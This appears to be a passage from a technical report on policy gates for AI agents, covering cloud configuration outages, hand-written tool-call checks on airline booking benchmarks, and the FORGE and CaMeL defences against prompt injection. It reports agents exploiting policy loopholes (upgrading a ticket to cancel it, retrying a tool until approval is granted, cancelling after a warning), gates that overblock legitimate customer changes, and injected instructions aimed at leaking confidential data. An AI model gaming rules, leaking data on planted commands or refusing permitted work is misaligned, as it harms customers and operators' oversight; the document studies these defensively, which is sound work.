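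Engineers identified the firewall as the cause 18 minutes after the release, and two minutes later they proposed switching it off worldwide. The shutdown took another five minutes because they logged in to their control panel through a Cloudflare product that was also down. Some staff had also lost access under a security rule that disables rarely used accounts. Switching off the firewall restored traffic but left customers without firewall rules for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

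### Switching off a rule, December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare began increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, to protect customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. It released this change gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off using a configuration system that reached every server within seconds.

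The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall evaluate another set of rules. Engineers disabled it with a "killswitch", a mechanism for stopping a misbehaving rule quickly. The firewall correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code was written as if every "execute" rule had produced a result. The skipped rule had not, so the program failed. According to Cloudflare (2025), the fault had been in the code for years. Engineers had used the killswitch many times, but never on this type of rule.

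The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and the firewall rules that Cloudflare manages. These customers accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. A newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

Unlike Google's policy, Cloudflare's rule data was valid. The emergency switch set off the failure, so disabling a rule needs testing just as adding one does. Cloudflare's network had also failed on 18 November, for about two hours and ten minutes, after an automatic update produced a data file that its bot-detection software could not handle. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces this to a change in database permissions. Cloudflare had started work on safer releases after that outage but had not finished when the December one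 occurred.

### When the checker is down: Kubernetes and failurePolicy

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its central component, the API server, receives requests to create, change or delete things in the cluster. Operators can attach an admission webhook, which makes the API server send certain requests to a separate checking program and wait for it to approve or reject them. A company might use one to reject any program that has no memory limit.

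The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the checker returns an error or times out. `Fail` refuses the request, and `Ignore` lets it through unchecked. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives `Fail` as the default and warns that this can block requests that comply with the policy. Gatekeeper, a widely used checker, defaults to `Ignore`. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* explains that Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find anything forbidden that got in while it was down.

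`Fail` can cause much more damage than a few refused requests. Egan, in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, describes an upgrade of a cluster that many development teams shared. A new copy of the API server tried to update an internal record while starting up. The webhook's checker did not respond, so the update timed out, and the server failed its health check and kept restarting. Machines in the cluster could no longer reliably report their health, so Google's automatic repair system treated them as broken and began destroying and recreating them in an endless loop. All the teams' applications went down.

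The policy covered only two kinds of network settings. The operators had configured the webhook too broadly, so the API server also sent the internal record for checking, though it was neither kind. They ended the outage by deleting the webhook, and later limited it to those two kinds.

Opletal's *Dealing with a Google Kubernetes Engine Cluster Outage* describes how the rule checker Gatekeeper prevented its own recovery at the Czech company Heureka. The company's test cluster ran on temporary machines that Google replaced every 24 hours, and one day the replacements left no copy of Gatekeeper running. Starting a new copy required approval from a copy that was already running. The team had exempted essential system components from Gatekeeper's rules, but the API server still sent requests about them to Gatekeeper, so the new machines could not start properly either. Google's support staff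 took more than two weeks to find the cause.

This dependency can go unnoticed for a long time. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* (Noble, 2022) describes a cluster that shut down its worker machines every night to save money. This worked for weeks, until someone installed an application with a webhook set to `Fail`. That evening the checker shut down with everything else, so the next morning it could not approve the job that would have restarted the cluster.

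Kubernetes exempts changes to webhook settings from webhook checks, so an administrator who can still reach the API server can delete a broken webhook. With Gatekeeper, deleting the webhook removes every admission check at once, so anyone with permission to edit those settings can suspend the policy.

### Treating rules with the same care as code

The Google and Cloudflare outages all followed changes to rules or settings, whereas no rule had changed in the Kubernetes cases. The companies released these changes faster than they release code, and with less testing. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls instant configuration changes "the core commonality" between its November and December outages.

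The companies treated these changes as data, but new data can make a program run code it has never run before. Google released its quota code in stages, but the policy that activated it two weeks later spread everywhere within seconds. At Cloudflare, code that had worked for years failed when a setting made it process a case it had never handled.

The table compares the likely effect of five safeguards. A schema check tests whether data has the required form, for example whether every necessary field is filled in.

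| Safeguard | Google, June 2025 | Cloudflare, July 2019 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Rejects the blank fields | Passes the pattern, which was valid | Passes the setting, which was valid |
| Dry run on live servers | Crashes them anyway | In use, and exhausted the processors | Triggers the same fault |
| Trial on a separate server | Reveals the crash | Reveals the problem if someone measures processor use | Reveals the fault if the server runs the older software |
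| Staged release | Limits the crash to the first region | Limits the damage to the employees' site | Limits the damage to the first servers |
| Quick rollback | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage |

Staged release is the only safeguard that would have limited the damage in all three cases without anyone foreseeing the particular fault. It works only if someone monitors each stage and the early stages resemble the rest of the system. For example, if Cloudflare had first tried the December change on servers running its newer software, the fault would not have appeared.

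Releasing rules in stages also delays urgent ones. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare decided to stage its firewall rule releases but kept the option of releasing rules worldwide immediately during an active attack. It also decided to switch to a matching engine with a guaranteed limit on running time, which directly addresses the risk of patterns that take too long to run.

Cloudflare (2026) says that after the 2025 outages it built a system that gradually releases configuration changes for products that handle customer traffic, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if problems appear. Cloudflare also created backup ways to log in to 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare (2026) attributes another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change meant to automate a risky manual task as part of this safety programme.

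Cloudflare's software now also keeps using the last working configuration if it cannot read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale". It fails open or closed only when no older version is available. This would suit many rule layers, because a malformed update would leave the old rules in force. But if the update was meant to ban an action urgently, the agent could keep taking that action, so the software needs to alert someone that the update failed.

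### What carries over to agents

On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. Google Cloud (2026) lists products for building customer-service agents among those affected. Many customers' requests depended on the filter's check, although it did not gate tool calls.

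A company that runs many copies of an agent will probably give them all the same rules, so one faulty update can stop every copy at once. The safeguards in the table apply to these rule updates with little change. If the gate crashes, agents that immediately retry their calls could overload it as it recovers, as Service Control's restarting tasks overloaded Google's database.

A faulty rule is harder to notice when it doesn't crash anything. The cloud outages produced many errors, and alarms went off within minutes. A gate that refuses a valid refund returns an ordinary refusal, which looks like normal operation. A staged release therefore has to track refusals as well as errors, and a small operator may not have enough traffic to reveal a problem this way.

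The earlier invented example had 293 refusals in 10,000 calls. Suppose the operator applies a new rule to 5% of those calls, or 500. About 15 refusals would be normal, and chance would often move that number up or down by about four. If the new rule wrongly blocks another 1% of those 500 calls, it adds only five refusals, which could easily be chance. With a million calls, the same 5% would produce about 1,465 normal refusals, typically varying by about 38, and the faulty rule would add 500. An operator of that size would see the problem in its totals, but the smaller one would have to read individual refusals or, before releasing the rule, replay past conversations against it.

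Dry runs are also less informative for agents than for web traffic. They can show which calls a new rule would have refused, but because they refuse nothing, they cannot show whether the agent would then have given up, asked the customer a question, tried a different tool or done something else. If the new rule will replace an old one, the old one needs to stay in force during the dry run, or forbidden calls will go through.

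Whether a gate should fail open depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. Gatekeeper's later audit works reasonably well for a cluster because an administrator can delete a forbidden program, but finding an improper payment the next day may not get the money back. An operator who makes a payment gate fail closed for this reason should still avoid the kind of circular dependency Heureka had. For example, if an agent's job includes restarting failed servers and its gate runs on one of them, the gate goes down when that server fails, and the agent can't get approval to restart it. A person then needs a way to repair the server without the gate's approval.

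## Four hand-written checks on an airline booking agent

The faulty updates at Google and Cloudflare set off alarms because requests began to fail. When an airline booking agent cancels a ticket it should not have, the tool returns no error, the agent reports success, and no alarm goes off. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation. They wrote four small gates for the τ²-Bench airline tasks and measured how much the gates reduced these violations.

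### Failures that raise no error

Reddy and colleagues ran their agent on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and found that 78% of observed failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. Running the agent again doesn't solve this, because nothing in the record shows which runs went wrong.

The 78% overstates what a gate could prevent, since a permitted call can also leave the database wrong, for example by booking the wrong flight. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated the two kinds of error in the airline domain. With Qwen3-235B, 54 of 100 runs included a change that was not in the benchmark's reference solution, but fixed rules found a policy violation in only 24.

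Having a language model read the transcripts afterwards does not reliably reveal the violations either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 airline and retail runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent changed data when it should have refused. Im then gave the transcripts to gpt-4.1-mini and asked whether each run had succeeded. It marked all 11 as successful, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, marked six of them as successful.

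### What the four gates read

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates in Python, working from the airline's written policy.

| Gate | Facts it needs | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Fare class, booking time, insurance, flight status | Cancelling an ineligible booking |
| Baggage | Cabin, membership level, current bags | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy |
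| Passenger count | Passengers in the booking and in the proposed update | Changing the number of passengers |
| Read before write | The agent's earlier lookups in the session | Changing a record the agent has not looked up |

The first three gates compare the call with the booking records. The fourth needs a log of the session, because the records do not show what the agent has looked at. It enforces good procedure, so it can refuse a change even when the customer is entitled to it.

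The agent had only the airline's tools, which let it edit the bookings that the gates read but not the gates themselves. The policy lets customers cancel business-class tickets, so an agent can upgrade an ineligible ticket to business class and then cancel it. The cancellation gate would read the new fare class and allow the call. *Soteria* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-mini doing this in one airline task and counts it as a policy violation, although the benchmark gave the run full credit. In the version of that task that Zhang and colleagues used, the reference solution makes the same upgrade.

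Such disagreements make it harder to say what a correct gate would do. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces problems in seven of the 50 airline tasks to ambiguous or conflicting policy clauses. The benchmark's successor, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the tasks, including all seven, but did not change the policy's wording. Under one clause, it now accepts a workaround in one task and requires the agent to refuse it in another. If a developer turned that clause into a single rule, the benchmark could mark the rule wrong on one of the two tasks.

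### Fifty tasks, five runs each

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times without gates and five times with them, for 250 runs per condition. Another model, gpt-4.1, played the customer. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the database. That copy had no gates, so a cancellation refused during the run would have gone through in the replay. The researchers therefore deleted refused calls from the record before scoring.

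Successful runs rose from 74 (29.6%) without gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2 points. The interval is wide because five runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so the researchers treated the task, rather than the run, as the unit of evidence.

They then repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task. Success rose from 231 of 750 runs (30.8%) to 323 (43.1%), a gain of 12.3 points, so the first result is unlikely to have come from lucky runs. The repeat does not show that the gates would work on new tasks, because the researchers wrote and selected them for the same tasks they tested them on. They acknowledge this and suggest testing the gates, unchanged, on unseen tasks.

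The gates also made the agent considerably more consistent from one run to the next. It succeeded in all five runs on 13 tasks (26.0%) with the gates, compared with four (8.0%) without them. The five-run score was 62% of the single-run score with the gates and 27% without them.

gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, is weak by current standards. Its results show that gates can help an agent that often breaks the rules, but a newer agent may break them much less often.

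### Where the 12.4 points came from

A gate can change the outcome only by blocking a call, so the researchers divided the tasks into 26 where a gate blocked at least one call and 24 where none did.

| Tasks | Successes without gates | Successes with gates | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A gate fired (26) | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 points |
| No gate fired (24) | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 points |

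With *p* for the share of tasks where a gate fired, the overall gain is:

total gain = *p* × (gain where a gate fired) + (1 − *p*) × (gain elsewhere)

*p* is 26/50, or 0.52. The first part is 0.52 × 19.2 = 10.0 points, and the second is 0.48 × 5.0 = 2.4 points. The gates cannot have caused the second part, and its confidence interval, from −5.0 to +14.2 points, includes zero. It is probably noise, since the behavior of the agent and the simulated customer varies from run to run. The best estimate of the gates' effect is therefore closer to 10 points than 12.

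Even on the 26 tasks, the gates made their 132 refusals in only 83 of the 130 runs. The other 47 runs had no refusals, so some of the 10.0 points may be noise too.

The formula also explains why a hand-picked set of tasks can make gates look much better than they are. On eight tasks with many forbidden requests, the same experiment showed a gain of 30.0 points. An airline whose customers rarely ask for forbidden changes should expect a smaller gain than the 50-task result.

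### One excellent gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as a false block if the reference solution made the same call, and as correct otherwise. They pooled several sets of runs and included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that was not in the main experiment. They also removed each of the five gates in turn and measured the change in the success rate.

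| Gate | Refusals | Right | Wrong | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, yet it was one of the four gates behind the 42.0% result. The five gates together had a precision of 80%, which would have been 92% without the baggage gate. An operator who looked only at the overall success rate would have seen a clear improvement and had no reason to suspect the baggage gate.

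Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. Its 161 correct refusals support this, but removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points. The removal test may be too noisy to measure the gate's effect. Removing the passenger-count gate, which was right every time, raised success by 4 points, and success changed by 5.0 points even on tasks where no gate fired. The researchers report no run with the cancellation gate alone, which would test their claim directly.

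The audit may also overcount false blocks by the read-before-write gate. Suppose the agent tries to make a permitted change before looking up the booking. The gate blocks the change, the agent looks up the booking, and the second attempt succeeds. The audit would count the first block as false because the reference solution contains the same change, even though the gate worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case with their own rules. The reference solution upgraded a basic economy ticket and then changed its flights, but the agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate blocked it, as the policy required.

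### What the agent does after a refusal

In task 48, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says. In tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the gated agent handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while the agent without gates did so in at most one of 16.

In task 39, by contrast, the gates repeatedly blocked the agent's calls, and the agent kept retrying without finding a permitted alternative. All five runs failed. The gates kept forbidden changes out of the database, but the customer's request was unresolved.

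When a gate refused a call, it returned the reason to the agent, and Reddy and colleagues note that these reasons may account for some of the improvement. They did not test refusals without reasons, or a prompt that stated the same rules more forcefully.

*LEANGUARD* includes the first of these comparisons, which used five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. When the monitor's message stated only that a call had not run, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 refused actions. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 48 of 526 and repeated refused calls less often. Overall task success was 68.9% with the bare refusal and 70.9% with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem to help agents recover, but most refused actions stayed unfinished either way.

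Zhang and colleagues tested whether blocking an agent's forbidden calls is still necessary if the agent has the relevant information. They started from the policy's text, as does *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates for tool calls. A language model turned the text into 16 rules, which they applied to Qwen3-235B in three ways. The first version only displayed what the rules implied about each booking. The second returned a forbidden call once with a warning, but allowed it if the agent repeated it. The third was an ordinary gate that blocked forbidden calls.

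| Use of the rules | Successful runs | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 39% | 26 |
| Display the facts | 52% | 4 |
| Warn once | 49% | 8 |
| Block | 54% | 0 |

With 100 runs per condition, the differences in success among the three versions are too small to be meaningful. Most of the improvement in task success may therefore come from giving the agent the relevant facts when it needs them. Only the block prevented every forbidden change that the rules covered. After a warning, one agent still cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

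### Tools that already refuse

As a control, Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. With gates, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs (62.5%) to 37 (57.8%). The drop is small enough to be chance, but they traced most of it to a coding error. When the agent corrected a mistaken call and tried again, the gate refused the corrected call, which the tool would have accepted.

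Other retail results are mostly consistent with this. Without checks, Im's agents made changes when the task called for none in 58 of 300 airline runs (19.3%), but in only two of 240 retail runs (0.8%). The tools may not fully explain this difference, since Im's retail tasks included few requests that the agent should refuse. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests with explained refusals, airline success rose from 68.8% to 71.2%, while retail success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One of its retail rules was stricter than the shop's policy and stopped 158 calls.

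Gates sometimes help in retail too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that, where its rules refused at least one call, success improved by 8.3 points on average in retail, compared with 31.1 in airline. A developer can check whether a particular gate is worth having by sending the tool forbidden calls in a test environment and seeing which ones it accepts.

A second control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly. Its functions generally return errors for bad calls, and the agents' main mistakes were calling functions in the wrong order or leaving the system in the wrong state. The gate checked calls against the available functions and refused none of them in 200 tasks. Agents succeeded on 52.5% of tasks without the gate and 51.0% with it, but the gate could not have caused this difference.

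The main finding still rests on one domain. Reddy and colleagues looked for another benchmark with permissive tools, rules that can be checked against records, scoring based on the final state, and customers who tempt the agent to break the rules. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but its users were cooperative, and only one of five trial gates fired. The telecoms tasks in τ²-Bench are not a suitable second test either. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of runs on those tasks, often by switching on roaming without being asked. The policy allowed all of these changes, so an eligibility gate would not have blocked any of them.

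### Stronger models

Reddy and colleagues also tried their four gates on OpenAI's gpt-5.2. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8. On the 18 tasks where the gates fired, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, although three of those tasks got worse. The newer model still attempted forbidden changes. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the researchers ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment.

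In later tests on other models, the gate that Zhang and colleagues built raised Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54% but made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which went from 73.0% to 75.5%. The likely reason is that Qwen3.6-35B rarely attempted calls that broke the rules. Without a gate, it did so in 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, so even a perfect gate could have rescued at most 3.5% of its runs. Most of its wrong changes came from calls that the policy permitted but that had incorrect details, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

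Model size did not predict the rate of attempts. An even smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted a forbidden change in only 3% of runs. Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand to test the gate on this model only if at least 15% of its runs contained such an attempt, so they skipped the test. An airline could estimate how often its own agent attempts forbidden changes by running the agent's past calls through the proposed rules before installing them.

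A gate that refuses too much can make a good agent worse. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) presents a method, known as ToolGuard, for turning policy documents into fixed code that checks tool calls. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested this code with three stronger models on the 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 tasks and make a change in the other 26. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed correctly in all four runs, without and with ToolGuard.

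| Agent | Should refuse (24) | Should make a change (26) | Total (50) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 | 23 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 | 36 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 | 24 → 22 |

GPT 5.4 became more consistent but succeeded less often. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, report that its average single-run success rate fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. The rate rose by 10.4 points on tasks that called for a refusal and fell by 22.1 points on tasks that called for a change. Weighted by the number of tasks, the refusals raised the overall average by 5.0 points and the changes lowered it by 11.5.

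The researchers were comparing ToolGuard with their own checkers, so they had an interest in finding its weaknesses. But their explanation fits the numbers. ToolGuard refused between 71% and 79% of the changes that the agents proposed, and its fixed error messages often led the agents to retry blindly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood to lose the most because it already handled 23 of the 24 refusal tasks correctly every time. ToolGuard could improve only one of those tasks, and with it the agent completed eight fewer of the tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change.

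## Rules that track where data came from: FORGE and CaMeL

The airline agent's gates could check a proposed call against the booking records and a log of earlier lookups. Whether to allow other calls depends on where their arguments came from. Suppose a company lets its assistant send email under two rules: text from a confidential file must stay inside the company, and a recipient's address must not come from a stranger's message. The assistant then proposes a call to `send_email` with an outside address and three sentences about prices.

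An assistant's call to send an email containing prices may be legitimate or a leak, depending on where the address and text came from. The user may have dictated both, or the assistant may have taken the prices from a confidential file and the address from a stranger's email that told it to send them there. The arguments are identical in both cases, so a deterministic gate that checks only the current call must treat them the same way, either blocking a legitimate email or letting the prices out. Searching the message for passages from confidential files would catch copied text, but a model can easily rephrase it.

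The gate therefore needs a record of where each value came from, called its provenance. Security researchers have studied such records since the 1970s under the name information-flow control, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent defences for agents in that tradition. FORGE and CaMeL apply the idea at different moments. FORGE lets the model read anything, then checks each action against a record of what came before it. CaMeL has the model write its plan before any untrusted data comes in.

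### FORGE's graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which first circulated in February 2026 under the name PCAS. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. It links a tool's result to the call that produced it, and a model's output to everything in the model's context, since any part of the context may have influenced the output.

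Before an action with outside effects runs, FORGE checks it against a policy written in Datalog, a logic language. A Datalog rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The sign `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". This small policy, adapted from FORGE's own example, blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it:

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
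Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Secret(e)  :- Sensitive(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
```

The table applies the policy to four events, counting each tool call and its result as one event.

| Event | What happens | Depends on | Tainted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads a stranger's email | – | Yes, as untrusted input | No |
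| 2 | It reads a confidential price list | 1 | Yes, through 1 | Yes, as sensitive input |
| 3 | It drafts a message | 1, 2 | Yes, through 1 | Yes, through 2 |
| 4 | It proposes sending the draft to an outsider | 3 | Yes, through 3 | Yes, through 3 |

Event 4 meets all three conditions of the last rule, so FORGE blocks it. If the assistant had never opened the price list, event 4 would be tainted but not secret, and the email would go out.

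Event 4 depends directly only on event 3, the assistant's draft, which has no label of its own. The engine still finds the problem because the second and fourth rules use their own conclusions as conditions. It applies them repeatedly until they produce no new facts, so it would also trace the price list through a hundred intermediate drafts. On a finite set of facts, this process always ends and gives the same answer.

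The policy is looser than the company's two rules. It would let the assistant send secret prices to an outsider as long as nothing untrusted was involved. Dropping `Tainted(a)` from the last line would prevent this. The rule about addresses is harder to enforce because the graph as drawn does not separate the address from the text.

The FORGE paper tests a policy of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini. The agent had to summarise a file containing a fake compliance-audit notice, with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE, it tried six times in five runs and FORGE blocked every attempt, while a legitimate internal email still went through each time. The test is a fair demonstration of the mechanism, but it covers only one attack on one small model.

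### Approvals and several agents

The same graph can cover several agents, so a rule can depend on what one agent did before another acted. FORGE's developers tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. Only one agent may query the US Food and Drug Administration's database, and it needs new approval from a supervisor each time another agent hands it a task.

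The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. The final answers were correct in all 15 runs either way. The agents got past the block by calling a registration tool until it granted approval, following the instructions in the refusal message. The test shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps, but it gives little evidence of whether the approval was meaningful.

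In another of FORGE's examples, a coding agent may not publish code until security scans have passed. The rule requires a passing scan after every edit. An agent that scans first and edits afterwards fails the check because the edit does not appear in the scan's history.

Some rules require judging content. In a third deployment, a manager's assistant may ask an employee's personal assistant when the employee is free, but must not learn about medical appointments. FORGE lets a Datalog rule call outside functions, and this rule calls a language model to read the reply. This makes the rule no longer deterministic in the ordinary sense, and FORGE's developers acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past it.

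### Six chosen tasks and all 164

FORGE's developers first tested it on three airline and three retail tasks from τ²-Bench, chosen to represent different kinds of policy violation. They ran each task five times with each of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Success rose from 52 of 90 runs without FORGE to 88 of 90 with it. The two remaining failures came from the agents' mistakes rather than from forbidden actions. The developers later ran all 164 airline and retail tasks four times per model.

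| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three chosen airline tasks | 37.8% | 97.8% | 60.0 points |
| All 50 airline tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% | 6.8 points |
| Three chosen retail tasks | 77.8% | 97.8% | 20.0 points |
| All 114 retail tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% | 1.1 points |

The test conditions differed slightly. For example, the larger test used a newer Gemini model and gave the written policy to the agents in both groups, while in the smaller test the agents with FORGE did not have it. But most of the difference in results probably comes from the choice of tasks. FORGE refused at least one call in 33 of the 150 pairs of a model and an airline task. Success rose by 31.1 points in those 33 pairs and did not change in the other 117, so the overall gain is 33/150 × 31.1, or 6.8 points.

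The way the tasks were chosen inflates the gain, as it did with the eight hand-picked tasks that Reddy and colleagues tried. The 88 of 90 result is good evidence that FORGE can stop those violations, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much an airline would gain.

FORGE's guarantee has the same limits as *LEANGUARD*'s proof, so it does not cover requirements missing from the formal policy. Both departments tell agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog policies left this out. In the airline tests, agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of their tool-calling turns with FORGE and 34.5% without it.

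### How restrictive labels spread

No customer in τ²-Bench plants commands in the agent's data, so these results provide little evidence about tracking sources. Tests with attackers provide more, and they show that how much the system disrupts ordinary work depends heavily on how finely it tracks where data came from.

The simplest method gives the agent's whole context one label. *APPA* (2026) defines a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *t* is its level of trust. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the readers they share and the lower of the two trust levels:

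(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

In an invented example, an assistant opens a salary file and an email from a supplier. The file has trust level 2, and only Ana and Ben are allowed to read it. The email has trust level 0, and only Ana and the supplier are allowed to read it. The assistant's context then takes the only reader the two documents share, Ana, and the lower trust level, 0. The assistant can no longer send Ben a note about lunch, even though the note contains nothing from either document. Each further document can remove readers or lower the trust level, but none can restore them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything" and the labels stop being useful.

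The FORGE paper measures the effect in AgentDojo, the test environment for prompt injection, by comparing two policies. The first comes from FIDES, an earlier system that labels the agent's context. This policy refuses any consequential call once the context contains untrusted content, and it keeps confidential content from going to anyone not cleared to receive it.

The second policy checks individual arguments. After the agent has read untrusted data, it may still send a message if the address appears in the user's request, in records the operator maintains or in another trusted source. The opening example lacked this rule about addresses. The user must also have asked for the kind of effect, such as a deletion, and in most cases for the particular target.

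Some targets are hard to check because the user never names them. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name can only come from a listing that a tool returns. FORGE finds the largest file in that listing and compares it with the agent's choice. But once the agent has deleted that file, a fresh listing has a new largest file, and the agent could delete that one too. FORGE therefore has a second rule that blocks the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing in the context.

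The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with a prompt that repeated the user's task after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Label on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Check on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, and the difference between their attack success rates, 0.6% and 0.9%, is within the variation from run to run. But with the context label, the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did with no policy. Checking each argument recovered a large part of that loss, though the agent's completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than with no policy.

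The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. The developers of a rival system ran the comparison, and they tested only FIDES's policy, applied to AgentDojo's standard agent. The full FIDES system also hides tool results from the planning model, which keeps some untrusted text out of that model's context. The comparison used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and fewer attacks might succeed against a current model even without a policy.

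*SPA* (2026) points out that a uniform rule about labels gives one guarantee for the whole system, while more detailed policies are only as good as the rules written for each tool. An operator with hundreds of tools has many such rules to get right and keep current.

Other remedies try to keep the labels from spreading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests recording how much information an output carries about each source, rather than only whether it carries any, and giving more trusted labels to data with a verified origin, such as signed documentation. The first idea would make the verdict depend on an estimate, and the second would require someone to decide whose signatures to trust.

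### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL reduces the problem by changing what the planning model sees. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced the system. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, who explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Willison had suggested using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the content of emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a short program:

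```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
name    = quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
doc     = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A command hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the program was complete before the system opened them. But it can still change the data that the quarantined model returns. If the command makes that model return the attacker's address, the last line of the program sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan is still the one the user wanted.

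CaMeL addresses this with its own interpreter, which runs the program line by line and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. `address` came from `notes`, so it inherits the notes' tags. Before each tool call, a short function written for that tool checks whether the arguments and their tags permit the call. For `send_email`, the function might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The attacker is not, so CaMeL refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

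CaMeL's tracking is more precise than FORGE's graph because the program shows which values went into each argument. If the plan had included the fixed text "Here is the document", that text would have come from the user's request alone. FORGE would treat the same text as dependent on the notes if the model that wrote it had read them.

In its main reported setting, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Google DeepMind found larger drops in task completion with some models. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite 67%, the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper. These figures aren't directly comparable with FORGE's because the models differ.

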